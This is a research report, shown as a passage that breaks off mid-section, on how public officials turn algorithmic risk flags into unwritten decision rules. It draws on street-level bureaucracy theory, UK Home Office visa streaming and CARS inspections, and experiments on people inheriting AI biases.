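# Informal rulebooks: how an algorithm's past outputs become unofficial decision rules for staff

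## Staff discretion, algorithmic flags and unwritten rules

Public bodies in many countries use algorithms to sort the cases that their staff decide. A program compares a visa application, a benefit claim or a report about a child with past records and attaches a flag, such as "high risk", or a risk score, a number estimating how likely some future or hidden event is. An official then makes the decision. Over months and years, officials may come to treat the flags as reasons in themselves and look for what the flagged cases seem to have in common. This report uses "informal rulebook" as a descriptive label, not an established term, for the unwritten decision criteria that result. Staff have drawn these criteria from an algorithm's past outputs, and no law, policy or manual contains them.

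A benefits officer might have thirty claims to close before the end of the day. The next claim is flagged "high risk", with no reason given. The papers are nearly in order, but the claimant has moved house twice in a year and one rent receipt is missing. The officer could lawfully pay or refuse. Writers on public administration call this freedom to choose among lawful outcomes discretion. Finding out what lies behind the flag would take an hour. Nobody is likely to ask about a refusal, but if a payment turns out to be fraudulent, people will ask why the officer passed over a warning. The officer refuses the claim, citing the missing receipt. This one decision doesn't create a rule, but if the next dozen flagged claimants have also moved recently, the officer may start to be wary of people who move.

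### Routines that become policy

The standard account of why officials work like this predates the algorithms. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) groups teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges together as "street-level bureaucrats", public employees who deal with individual citizens and have wide discretion over the benefits and penalties those citizens receive. Detailed rules do not remove that discretion, and may even enlarge it, because staff have to choose which rules to apply. American welfare regulations were so long and changed so often that staff could keep to only the most basic of them, and police officers could not make an arrest for every offence they saw.

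Staff are always short of time, because demand for a public service tends to grow to meet whatever they can supply, and a worker who finishes early gets more cases. Their goals are also vague, because the public wants agencies to be both generous and vigilant, or to both punish and rehabilitate, and is unwilling to give up either aim. Staff cope by inventing shortcuts and privately settling on a simpler version of the job. Managers often haven't approved any of this, but Lipsky thought the agency could hardly function without it. One shortcut is "rubber-stamping", in which a worker accepts somebody else's judgment to avoid making an independent one. Lipsky had in mind the judgments of other people, such as colleagues and outside professionals, but a worker can accept an algorithm's flag in the same way.

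His best-known claim is that the routines of these workers "effectively become the public policies they carry out". Most people deal with the state through a clerk or a police officer and seldom through a legislature, and the clerks' combined decisions are what the agency does. If the regulations entitle every claimant to an individual assessment but the clerks turn away anyone with an incomplete form, the policy claimants face is that only people with complete forms are assessed.

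Such routines can start with one person and come to be shared by a whole office. Lipsky noted that some school staffs and police departments had developed a common view of their work against their supervisors' wishes, and that hiring like-minded people helped to maintain it. The political theorist Bernardo Zacka saw the early stage of this process during eight months as a receptionist at an antipoverty agency in the north-eastern United States, which he describes in *When the State Meets the Street* (2017). On the first day, a case manager invited him to send over any client without an appointment who he thought needed to see someone, but she gave no criterion. He learned the expected standards by talking with colleagues, whose advice varied considerably, so such talk does not always produce one rule. These standards also leave little trace in official figures. Agranoff's review of Zacka's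 book quotes the social policy scholar Evelyn Brodkin on informal patterns of practice that reshape a policy without showing up in performance data.

### From the street to the screen

Lipsky's workers had paper files and met their clients, but Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, argued that computers had since moved discretion away from such workers in some agencies. They followed the office that awarded student grants in the Netherlands, where officials at first had great leeway. A head of department once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anybody who could afford a car could pay for their own education. Women received smaller grants than men because they could supposedly sew their own clothes. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, call understandings of this kind informal codes. The sewing rule was unwritten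 and no algorithm had suggested it, so an unwritten rule found in an office that uses an algorithm did not necessarily come from the algorithm.

The office brought in computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. Automating each step required standardizing the one before it, and the software gradually took over the assessment. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for each award, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. A 1986 law fixed the criteria in detail. Clerks typed in the students' forms, the computer produced the decision, and a person examined the case only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy, since staff handle cases only through software that has already settled most of the questions. From about 1996 students increasingly entered their own data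 and the clerks began to disappear. In the resulting system-level bureaucracy no official takes part in ordinary cases, and discretion lies with the designers who turn statutes into code. Their choices can be wrong in law, as when an administrative court rejected the interpretation of the travel expense rules built into the grants software.

Flags matter most at the middle stage of this development, when software selects cases and people still decide them. Zouridis and colleagues report that a computer made 77% of decisions on Dutch child benefit in 2014. Civil servants handled the rest, either because the system had flagged a case as a possible fraud risk or because the case had a foreign element and incomplete data. Staff in that position see an unrepresentative sample of the public. They may notice that many flagged families share some feature, but they can't easily learn how many unflagged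 families share it too.

Researchers disagree about how far this shift has gone. Bovens and Zouridis confined their argument to large "decision-making factories" that apply detailed law to thousands of similar cases, and left open whether it would hold for teaching or policing. Zacka warns against overstating the speed and reach of the change, and observes that recent reforms have given front-line staff in some agencies more discretion. *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues, 2020) offers a theoretical reason to doubt that software simply removes discretion. It draws on the sociologist Michel Crozier's study of a French state monopoly that had rigid rules for nearly everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, so they gained the power to decide how and when to do it. By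 analogy, human discretion in an automated system is concentrated where the algorithm's workings remain uncertain. A flag without reasons creates this kind of uncertainty, because somebody has to decide what it means.

### How a flag could become a rule

Put together, these accounts suggest a route from single flags to a rule, in six steps.

1. Flags arrive repeatedly, in the same form and on the same sort of case. A tool that marked one claim a year would give staff nothing to learn from.
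2. Staff notice what the flagged cases share. Caseworkers already reason in this manner: the LSE Review of Books, in its *Book Review* (2018) of Zacka's work, describes case managers comparing each new case with familiar ones and noting the differences that matter. When the screen gives no reasons, the shared feature is a guess, and the guess may be wrong. The benefits officer's flagged claimants may have moved house often, while the algorithm was responding to something else that frequent movers tend to have.
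3. Following the flag is quicker and safer than departing from it. An override, a decision that goes against the algorithm's recommendation, usually takes longer to justify and exposes the official to blame.
4. Few errors come back to correct the habit. A person wrongly refused may give up instead of appealing. If the agency then records the refusal as a confirmed bad claim and trains the next version of the tool on it, the result is a feedback loop, in which decisions that the algorithm shaped become the data that later seem to justify it.
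5. Colleagues pass the pattern on, as advice to a newcomer or as a remark over a difficult file.
6. The pattern outlives the tool, or spreads to decisions for which nobody designed it.

This is a hypothesis. Evidence from visa processing, fraud detection, employment services, child protection and immigration detention bears on different parts of it, and some links are stronger than others. There is good evidence that caseworkers consult one another. *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller, 2021) draws on a workshop with about 35 Danish caseworkers, followed by interviews and observation in job centres. It stresses that casework is collaborative, even though the records present each decision as one person's work, and cites a family department where staff asked colleagues for their views when they were stuck on a case. The same research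 gives a reason to doubt the second step, that staff learn from an algorithm's outputs. The caseworkers struggled to understand a prediction of long-term unemployment and were unsure of its value, and people who don't understand an output may well not learn from it.

The third step faces a more direct objection from *From Satisficing to Artificing*, in which Snow interviewed street-level bureaucrats about the algorithmic tools they used. They most often combined the tool with their own judgment, less often ignored it, and rarely deferred to it. Interviews have a weakness here, since few professionals like to say they follow a machine, and a person who has absorbed a tool's pattern would sincerely report using their own judgment. Still, the finding rules out assuming that staff automatically follow flags.

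What staff learn from an algorithm is not necessarily bad. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, divide discretion into professional expertise, value judgments and rules of thumb, and point out that reading algorithmic outputs has become a skill in its own right, though accounts of expertise tend to omit it. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, cites emerging evidence that people can learn to make better decisions by working with AI, and calls for measurement over longer periods. An informal rulebook might even be more accurate than the habits it replaced. It is troubling because nobody with authority adopted it, so the people it affects cannot read or contest it. British inspectors similarly warned that a tool for sorting visa applications could become a "de facto" decision-maker.

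Official documents seldom show whether an algorithm's outputs have become unofficial rules for staff. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of government AI systems, discusses a name-matching tool at the border agency that produces ranked matches and security flags. The register gives almost no detail on how officers review them, so a reader cannot tell whether a flag is advice, a compulsory trigger for further screening or an informal rule of thumb.

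### Four things that look alike

From outside, an office whose decisions match its algorithm's flags could be doing any of several things, and each calls for different evidence.

| | What happens | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | An official follows the output shown for the present case | Similar files get different decisions depending on whether a flag appears, and the difference goes away when the flag does |
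| Learned criterion | A person has inferred a rule from past outputs and applies it even when no output appears | After using the tool, staff decide unflagged files by the inferred feature, more than they did before or than colleagues who never used it |
| Shared office rule | Colleagues pass a learned criterion on and expect one another to follow it | Newcomers who never saw the outputs apply the criterion, and colleagues correct those who depart from it |
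| Software constraint | The system itself limits the outcomes or the reasoning, and staff cannot change this case by case | Code or menus that exclude an option, and outcomes that shift on the date of an update |

The Dutch grant officers who pressed the button in the early 1980s belong in the first row because they could still formally reject the computer's proposal. The clerks who replaced them after 1986 belong in the last row because they typed in forms and had no decision to make. Staff across an office shared the sewing rule, but it did not come from an algorithm. None of these examples demonstrates a learned criterion, which is the hardest of the four to establish.

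A high rate of agreement with an algorithm does not establish that staff have turned its past outputs into a rule either. Suppose an algorithm flags 100 claims, and a careful reader would refuse 90 of them on the papers alone. One officer never looks at the flags, reads everything and refuses those 90. A second refuses every flagged claim except ten where a lawyer has telephoned. A third ignores the flags but refuses everyone who has moved recently, which describes 90 of the 100 claimants. All three agree with the algorithm on 90% of the flagged claims, and the differences between them show only when somebody hides the flags. The first officer then carries on as before, the second no longer has anything to go by, and the third still refuses people who have moved, including some with sound papers whom the algorithm would never have flagged. An investigator would still need to know how the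 third officer decided claims before the tool arrived, because the suspicion of movers could be the officer's own older prejudice.

The difference affects which remedies work. Switching off the tool ends deference to it at once but does not remove a criterion that staff have learned from it. Retraining one officer does little to change a rule that the whole office expects its members to follow, and training cannot add a missing option to a menu. Courts ask whether a practice amounts to a rule, or whether a score amounts to a decision, and their distinctions do not necessarily match these four.

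### Why automation bias is a different problem

Much of the research on people and algorithms concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as over-reliance on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It can lead people to act on wrong advice or miss a problem that the system failed to flag. The concept applies to individual decisions, in which staff respond to an output or treat its absence as meaningful. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) distinguishes this behaviour from an institutional pattern that the scholar Ben Green identified, in which policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms work in practice as rubber stamps. Rubber-stamping requires an output to approve, whereas staff can follow an informal rulebook even when the system shows them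 nothing.

Automation bias may be weaker in real offices than in the laboratory. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field.

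Professionals can also agree with an algorithm because of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and credit evidence that fits what one already believes. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, found that police officers trusted and followed AI recommendations that matched their intuitive professional judgment, and that explanations made no difference to their trust. Experiments in *Human AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* also found that people were more likely to follow advice that matched a group stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. However, this pattern did not appear among 1,345 civil servants tested shortly after a Dutch scandal over childcare benefits. In the benefits office, confirmation bias would mean that the officer already distrusted people who move and welcomed flags that seemed to support that distrust.

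To isolate automation bias, researchers record a person's own judgment, then show the system's output and count how often a wrong output overturns a correct judgment, as *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, explains. According to *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, the best-studied remedy also makes people decide before they see the recommendation, which reduces over-reliance, although people like such designs less. Neither the test nor the remedy would catch a criterion that staff have learned from the algorithm's past outputs, because an officer who has absorbed the pattern will apply it in the first judgment, before any output appears. When the flag then matches that judgment, the experiment will wrongly record the judgment as independent of the algorithm.

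## UK visa applications sorted into red, amber and green

From 2015 to 2020 the Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration, used a program called the streaming tool to rate visa applications green (low risk), amber (medium risk) or red (high risk). An entry clearance officer then decided whether to issue the visa. Officers received the rating with the application, so they never made a first judgment without it that researchers could use for comparison. Much of what outsiders know about the tool's effect comes from the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, a statutory watchdog whose staff read case files, watch officers at work and ask for statistics. The Chief Inspector at the time, Bolt (2017), warned in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* that the tool might become "a de facto decision-making tool".

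### How an application got its colour

When Bolt's inspectors first examined the tool, it worked as a decision tree, a fixed series of yes/no questions that ended in a colour. Staff in Croydon, the south London office that had used the tool since early 2015, remembered that some normally green applications had turned amber when one question was temporarily lost. From early 2018 all applications went through a third version, a database that scored several factors and converted the scores into a colour. Bolt (2020), in *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme*, lists the applicant's nationality, age, travel history and reason for travel among these factors, along with details from local risk profiles, such as occupation or sponsor. The database also used a year of data on immigration "harm", which enforcement staff had linked to particular groups of applicants. Two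 people whose applications differed only in nationality could therefore get different colours because of how earlier travellers from their countries had behaved.

The use of nationality had a legal basis. British equality law treats nationality as part of race and normally forbids officials to discriminate by it, but a minister may authorise closer scrutiny of applications from listed nationalities. In its reply to Bolt's 2020 report, the Home Office described this list as one of several criteria that the tool applied in combination. It refused to publish the list, arguing that disclosure would help people manipulate the system and harm relations with other countries. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much weight the tool gave to nationality, or whether nationality alone was ever enough for a red rating. The authorisation covered only scrutiny, so officers still had to decide each application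 under the Immigration Rules, whatever its colour. For a visitor, this meant considering, among other things, whether the applicant could pay for the trip and would leave at the end of it.

### What the colour changed

The colour influenced who decided an application. New officers in Croydon began with greens and moved on to ambers and reds as they gained experience. In Sheffield, junior staff decided green and amber student applications, while higher-grade staff decided the reds. Istanbul, which adopted the tool in August 2016, had a fourth rating, "super green", for people who had travelled to the UK before in similar circumstances. Junior staff could decide these because they needed little or no judgment. Ambers and reds also got more "enrichment", the Home Office's word for extra checks such as verifying a document, phoning an employer or interviewing a sponsor in the UK.

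Officers also had much less time for a green application. The table shows the daily benchmarks for visit visas in Croydon, the minutes these allow per application in a 7.5-hour working day, and officers' decisions in January and February 2017.

| Rating | Decisions expected per officer per day | Minutes per application | Applications decided | Share issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 75 | 6 | 13,560 | 96.4% |
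| Amber | 35 | 13 | 3,662 | 81.1% |
| Red | 25 | 18 | 6,421 | 48.6% |

Istanbul's daily target for each officer was 70 green applications or 100 "super greens". At a peak in late 2016, officers averaged 137 decisions a day, which Bolt calculated as just over three minutes per decision. Senior managers replied that they had borrowed extra decision makers and that some people may have worked longer days, so the real pace may have been a little slower. Even so, officers had little time for decisions that can depend on bank statements and employers' letters. Bolt warned that demanding targets could make confirmation bias worse.

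Officers also kept less on file for green applications. Under the guidance, when they issued a visa they kept no documents and relied on a written note of their reasons. In 13 of the Croydon files that inspectors sampled, the note was the same pasted paragraph with slight variations. It usually recorded that the application was rated green and low risk and that the officer was satisfied with the evidence, but it included no specific facts about the applicant. Croydon staff said they had been told locally to paste it, although they had been trained to write individual notes. UK Visas and Immigration, the part of the Home Office that runs the visa system, denied that any local guidance existed. On one amber application, the pasted paragraph recorded extra checks that officials later admitted nobody had carried out.

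Inspectors found no generic or incomplete notes among the 40 they sampled in Istanbul, which also used ratings, so the tool alone doesn't explain the pasting. This was a shared habit in writing up decisions. It doesn't show how officers reached them, and the missing documents make that hard to reconstruct. For 81 of the 409 decisions sampled across the two offices, inspectors could not confirm from the retained papers that the decision was reasonable.

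### Whether the colours became rules

Officers could grant green applications and refuse red ones without anyone's approval. They needed a manager's agreement before granting a red application, and managers also had to review refusals of green ones. The Home Office intended some of the other decisions to be checked at random, but Croydon's managers told inspectors that they had been unable to do any of these checks. This arrangement guarded against officers who ignored a warning, but it could not catch those who granted green applications without reading them or refused red ones on weak grounds.

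In the first two months of 2017, Croydon's officers refused about 490 green applications and approved about 3,120 red ones, a total of over 3,600 decisions that went against the rating. Croydon had five managers to review these decisions, so each would have had around 17 to review every working day, on top of other duties. The roughly 13,000 green applications that officers approved, more than half of all visit visa decisions, required no check.

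These figures rule out the simplest version of Bolt's warning, that a red rating meant refusal. Officers issued visas for nearly half the red applications, even though each of those visas required a manager's agreement. The results for settlement applications, from people who want to live in the UK, also contradict that version. In those two months Croydon issued visas for 72% of the reds and only 62.5% of the ambers. A red rating may still have made officers more likely to refuse doubtful cases, since refusing needed no approval. Nobody knows how many of the 3,300 or so refused visitors would have got a visa if their applications had been rated green.

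The evidence that the rating had become a decision rule is stronger for green. The 96% issue rate doesn't establish this, since careful officers would also issue nearly every green if the tool sorted well. But officers also had an incentive to issue greens, because issuing one could take six minutes and a pasted paragraph, while refusing one required a written notice of reasons and a manager's review. When inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to use the rating to justify them, although they had earlier described it as simply an indicator of risk. Bolt's 2020 report quotes a later internal table of required checks, which includes the comment that "Green cases should normally fall to be issued" and that refusals of greens should be minimal if staff were refining and using the tool properly.

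That comment does not fully fit the idea of an informal rulebook, because it was written down. But it was an internal remark about quality control, not part of the Immigration Rules, and applicants could neither read nor challenge it. Separate guidance on streaming warned offices not to set expected issue rates for each colour, in case this biased staff. Officers therefore worked under a presumption that appeared in an internal document even though the streaming guidance discouraged it. Applying that presumption rigidly might have been unlawful, since English law does not let officials fetter their discretion.

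All of this is circumstantial evidence that staff deferred to the colour ratings, but it isn't evidence that they had learned a criterion from them. Even to establish that staff deferred, inspectors would have had to hide the colour from them on a random sample of green-rated applications.

### Later criticism and the Home Office's reply

UK Visas and Immigration strongly disputed the 2017 warning, and Bolt partly accepted its argument in his 2020 report. On a visit to Croydon in August 2019, he had watched an officer grant visas for two linked red applications after checking employment, income and the purpose of the visit. Staff told him that the issue rates for visitors from Africa at the time were 55% for reds and 99.5% for greens. Bolt was confident that officers did not refuse reds automatically, but he was less sure that they assessed every green on its merits, given the near-100% issue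 rate, the daily targets and the limited capacity for checking.

The pace had eased by then, and Croydon expected 54 greens a day where it had once expected 75. Even so, in each of the four offices that inspectors visited, some staff were concerned about over-reliance on the tool, and a number of decision makers complained that it was "dumbing down" their role. Managers answered that the tool only highlighted known risks. The complaint matters for how a rule might form, because an officer who starts on greens and always sees the colour gets little practice at judging risk in any other way. There is some evidence on the managers' side, however. In the first ten months of 2018 Croydon's managers reviewed almost 34,000 decisions and overturned 2% of them, so formal review seldom forced officers back into line. (The figure for 2017 was 11%, and a quiet word before the decision would not show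 up in either.)

Members of Parliament with an interest in Africa were meanwhile running their own inquiry and complained of "irrational and biased decision making". Bolt told them he could not tell from his inspections whether decisions on African applicants were balanced and fair. He recommended that the Home Office publish a plain explanation of the tool and set up checks covering all three colours, which would have closed the gap in checks on visas issued to applicants rated green.

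The Home Office accepted this recommendation but declined to release anything further about the method or the data, referring instead to an explanation the immigration minister had already given in a parliamentary debate and a letter in 2019. Its reply describes no new check on green-rated applications that were approved.

### Refusals that seem to justify the rating

Early in 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a digital rights group, brought a legal challenge against the tool. They alleged that it amounted to unlawful race discrimination and contained feedback loops that could lead to further discriminatory decisions (Neal, 2023, *An inspection of visit visa operations*).

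In an invented example of how such a loop could work, 1,000 people apply from each of two countries, and 100 in each group are ineligible. The tool rates everyone from the first country red and everyone from the second green. Officers check red applications closely and catch 80% of the ineligible applicants, but they check green ones lightly and catch 30%. The example assumes that officers never refuse anyone who is eligible.

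| | Country rated red | Country rated green |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ineligible applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Ineligible applicants refused | 80 | 30 |
| Recorded refusal rate | 8% | 3% |
| Ineligible people among those given visas | 20 of 920 (2.2%) | 70 of 970 (7.2%) |

Applicants from the two countries are equally likely to be ineligible, and their refusal rates differ only because officers checked one group more closely. An analyst who sees only those rates will conclude that applicants from the first country are nearly three times as risky, and will leave the ratings as they are. This preserves the mistake without enlarging it. The mistake would grow if the Home Office took the 3% as a reason to check greens even less. If officers then caught only 20% of the ineligible greens, the recorded rate would fall to 2%. Checking a random sample from both countries with equal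 care would expose the error, because officers would find about 10% ineligible in each.

The bottom row of the table complicates the campaigners' argument. If every ineligible person who got a visa went on to break its conditions, and officials recorded every breach, data on visa holders' behaviour would make the green country look worse. Whether the tool had a damaging feedback loop therefore depends on which records it used.

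Bolt's account does not show that a past refusal raised the score of a later applicant from the same country. The documents do establish that nationality was an input, that the tool used data on immigration harm, and that staff updated it with feedback from decision makers. The internal guidance also lists issue rates and previous refusals among the "building blocks" of streaming, which seems to match the loop the campaigners described. But the list includes productivity expectations and managers' reviews, which are not facts about an applicant, so it may describe the whole workflow rather than what went into the score. Some of the harm data concerned breaches of visa conditions after arrival, and those records would tend to correct the loop, unless enforcement officers were also checking the same nationalities more closely.

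In September 2018, an internal review of Indian applications found that officers had issued visas in 65% of the cases rated red and 88% of those rated amber, and concluded that the streaming criteria "could be tighter". The reviewers used officers' decisions to judge how the tool should be corrected. That is sensible if officers judge independently, but if they rely on the colours, their agreement with a rating only appears to confirm it.

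The Home Office suspended the tool on 6 August 2020 in response to the legal challenge, so no court ruled on either allegation.

### Complex and non-complex applications

The replacement dropped the colours and, for a while, nationality. Staff answered four questions by hand: whether the applicant had recently travelled to or lived in certain European countries, whether the trip would cost no more than a tenth of the applicant's annual income, whether the applicant or a sponsor had been in work for two years, and whether the stay would last less than a month. Three favourable answers made an application "non-complex" and sent it to a junior officer, while the rest were "complex" and went to a more senior one. In October 2021 the Home Office brought back the list of nationalities, and in November it automated part of the process as the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS). By the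 end of 2022 the system had 41 risk profiles, covering 21 nationalities, that sent matching applications to the complex stream. Neal found that it did not route people on nationality alone, except for four nationalities that it treated as low risk.

One manager told Neal's inspectors that under the old system "red was refuse and green was issue", and that the new routing didn't influence decisions as much. This is the bluntest description of a colour rule in these inspections. But it is one person's recollection, made while praising the new system, and the Croydon figures contradict it for red. It may reflect how people talked about the colours more than how they made decisions.

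Officers in 2023 mostly said they ignored the routing. In 81 of 100 sampled applications, inspectors found no evidence that it had influenced the decision. In the other 19, the officer had recorded taking the routing into account, but staff said this was standard wording. As with Snow's interviews, officers' accounts can't show whether the routing influenced them, but some had a reason to be sceptical of it. The staff who entered the data made so many mistakes that one decision maker had "no faith" in the output.

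The routing could shape outcomes even if nobody deferred to it. A junior officer with a non-complex application could either issue the visa or pass the case up to the complex stream, but only issuing counted towards the officer's target of 40 to 50 decisions a day. The restriction to these two options resembles a software constraint, but it came from the division of work between grades.

Neal's inspectors also found several local practices that were not in official policy, the closest thing in the visa evidence to informal rulebooks. One office required staff to refer first-time travellers from Africa to a senior caseworker. The official table of checks mentioned first-time travellers but did not require this referral or single out any continent, and inspectors were not satisfied that the practice had a legal basis. Nobody traced where the rule came from, so it may have had nothing to do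 with CARS or the streaming tool. Another office used a digital notebook that inspectors considered a set of "de-facto" risk profiles outside the system. At least part of its content came from an intelligence alert, not from an algorithm's outputs.

In one office, the staff who allocated work noticed that colleagues kept passing applications labelled non-complex up to senior officers when they came from certain visa application centres, the places abroad where people hand in their papers. The allocators began to ignore the label on applications from those centres and sent them straight to senior officers. They had drawn this rule from the tool's results and their colleagues' corrections, and they used it to overrule the tool. It seems that an informal rulebook can be a list of cases in which staff should not trust the algorithm.

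Some junior officers applied the system's criteria themselves, which is closer to the learned criterion described earlier. They knew the indicators in the risk profiles and looked for them in applications that CARS had marked non-complex. One explained that if an application matched, say, three indicators, their instinct was to pass it up. However, they seem to have known the list of indicators rather than inferred it from past outputs, and they referred these applications rather than refusing them. Applicants whose cases were passed up still tended to wait longer. Of the applications that arrived on 1 November 2022, 66% of those passed up took more than 15 working days, against 7.5% of those that stayed non-complex. In Liverpool, junior officers got no feedback on whether the cases they passed up had really been complex, so they had little chance to find out whether their instinct was sound.

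Managers had made at least one unofficial rule themselves. Under published policy, a checking team reviewed any application that matched a risk profile before an officer decided it. For one nationality this created too much work, so managers had officers decide first. Officers could then refuse an application without the extra checks, but had to send it for checks if they wanted to issue a visa. As a result, the checks could no longer prevent a mistaken refusal.

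The new policy addressed the earlier gap in reviewing green applications by requiring reviewers to examine 10% of decisions in both streams every day, whether or not anything looked unusual. Inspectors found that reviews fell short when an office took on many new staff, who presumably needed them most.

CARS is still in use. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of overstayers*, describes an inspection from March to October 2025, by which time the system had expanded beyond visit visas to some student and family routes. From January 2024 to June 2025, it sent 896,185 visit applications, 21.2% of the total, to the complex stream. The Home Office maintains that CARS is not a decision-making tool. Inspectors agreed that it saved resources, but said that the routing affects how much scrutiny an application gets and that people will inevitably mistrust the system while its profiles remain secret.

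The profiles rest mainly on two sets of records: asylum claims by people who had been given visas, and refusals for deception, such as submitting false documents. Refusals for deception are open to the problem in the worked example, because officials find more forgeries where they look harder. Neal reports that after CARS began routing applications to Croydon's checking team, the team found 80 to 100 forgeries in a single week, notably more than before. Those forgeries were real, but each resulting refusal can then count as evidence for the profile that prompted the check, while forgeries in the non-complex stream are more likely to go unrecorded. The inspectors' reports therefore document a way that refusals could affect later routing under CARS, which they don't do for the streaming tool, but they don't measure how much this distorts the profiles. Asylum claims are less vulnerable, since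 they depend on what people do after they arrive. Data on overstaying might also help correct the distortion, but Tuckett explains that the profiles leave it out because the Home Office's departure records are too unreliable.

Daily benchmarks also remain. Decision makers told the 2025 inspectors that the benchmarks were hard to meet, and that meeting some of them meant skipping checks or interviews that might have helped. The inspectors heard of no attempt to measure how this affected rates of overstaying or other abuse, and recommended that the Home Office make sure the benchmarks did not compromise the quality of decisions.

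## Experiments on whether people learn an algorithm's rule and keep it

Officers in the visa offices saw the colour before they decided, so nobody could tell what they would have done without it. In an experiment, researchers can test whether people who have worked with an algorithm have learned a criterion from it, by taking the output away and checking whether they still decide differently from people who never saw it. Most of the experiments described here used invented medical tasks, and none involved public officials deciding cases.

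### A false rule about tissue samples

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, chose a task that people could easily do well alone. Each picture showed a "tissue sample", a square of 2,500 dark pink and light yellow cells mixed at random, and participants had to decide whether the patient had an invented disease. For half of the participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light. The other half used the opposite rule, but the description below follows the first version. The percentages of dark and light cells were 80/20, 70/30, 60/40, 40/60, 30/70 or 20/80.

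The researchers then randomly assigned participants to two groups. Both groups classified the same 60 samples, but one group saw a label above each sample, "positive" or "negative", that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had fixed these labels in advance. Fifty were right, but all ten of the 40/60 samples were labelled positive, although they had more light cells and should have been negative. None of these ten appeared among the first ten samples, so participants had time to develop some trust in the AI. In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, the group with labels misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten 40/60 samples, and the group without labels misclassified 0.7.

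That result shows deference to the AI, since the wrong label was on the screen. The second experiment, with 199 people recruited online, added a phase without labels. In the third, another 197 online volunteers worked both with and without the AI, in different orders, and on-screen messages indicated when it was off. The table gives the share of 40/60 samples that each group misclassified.

| Experiment | Order of work | First phase | Second phase |
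|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | With AI, then without | 35% | 18% |
| 2 | Without AI throughout | 6% | 5% |
| 3 | With AI, then without | 37% | 33% |
| 3 | Without AI, then with | 7% | 37% |

In the second and third experiments, people who had worked with the AI kept making its mistake after its labels disappeared. Their error rate fell by about half in the second experiment, so part of the original effect was deference to the labels, but the rate hardly fell in the third.

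The unassisted phases also included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. The instructions gave no answer for these, and the AI had never labelled one, so participants can't have been recalling its labels. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI classified an average of 2.91 of the five in the direction of its earlier mistake, against 2.15 among those who had not. In the third, the averages were 3.72 and 2.65. These differences are modest. *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* (Vicente, Matute and colleagues, 2025), a study about medical training, again found that people who had used a biased AI made more of its errors both during the assisted phase and afterwards.

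### Learning or lingering carelessness

Vicente and Matute raise another possible explanation for these results. Participants may have stopped looking closely at the cells while the labels were on the screen, and may have taken a while to return to slower, more effortful work after the labels disappeared. Their later mistakes would then come from lingering inattention rather than a learned rule.

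Vicente and Matute give two reasons to doubt that a slow return to careful work fully explains the errors. If it did, the errors should have dwindled as the unassisted phase went on, but in the third experiment they did not fall significantly. Carelessness also doesn't explain why people leaned in one particular direction on the 50/50 samples.

Their error rates for the other mixtures also suggest that they weren't just being careless. A 60/40 sample is as close to the dividing line as a 40/60 sample, so a careless person should get both wrong. After the AI had gone, its former users misclassified only 1% to 2% of the 60/40 samples, which it had labelled correctly, but 18% and 33% of the 40/60 samples.

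This would happen if some participants had moved the dividing line. The instructions made a sample positive when more than 50% of its cells were dark, but the AI's labels consistently fitted a rule that made it positive when at least 40% were dark. Someone who had learned that rule would get the 40/60 samples wrong, call the 50/50 samples positive, and classify everything else correctly. Vicente and Matute didn't ask participants to state a rule, so this explanation is inferred, and some people may have acquired only a vague sense that such samples tended to be positive. Even so, this is fairly good evidence of a learned criterion, and better than anything in the visa inspections.

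In the unassisted phase of the third experiment, individual error rates varied widely around the average of 33%, which suggests that some people repeated the AI's mistake on most of the 40/60 samples while others rarely made it. In an office whose staff responded like this, some officials would have adopted the algorithm's pattern and others would not, so the office would not have a single informal rulebook.

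The experiments also provide little evidence of how long people keep such a rule. The unassisted phase immediately followed the assisted one, and in later versions the whole task took about 13 or 14 minutes.

### Answering before the output appears

If people pick up an algorithm's mistakes because they never form a judgment of their own, then practice without it should protect them. The third experiment tested this with a group that began without the AI. These participants classified 40 samples unaided and got 7% of the 40/60 ones wrong, so they could do the task. When the AI came on, their error rate on those samples rose to 37%, the same as in the group that had used it from the start, so practice did not protect them from deferring to the AI. The experiment did not then remove the AI to test whether practice had protected them from learning its mistakes.

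Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, used a stricter safeguard by having people answer each question before they saw the AI's answer. Participants looked at sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. The researchers had trained the AI, a neural network, on 5,000 judgments by 50 earlier participants. Those participants were slightly biased, calling 53% of the sets sad, but the network called 65% of new sets sad.

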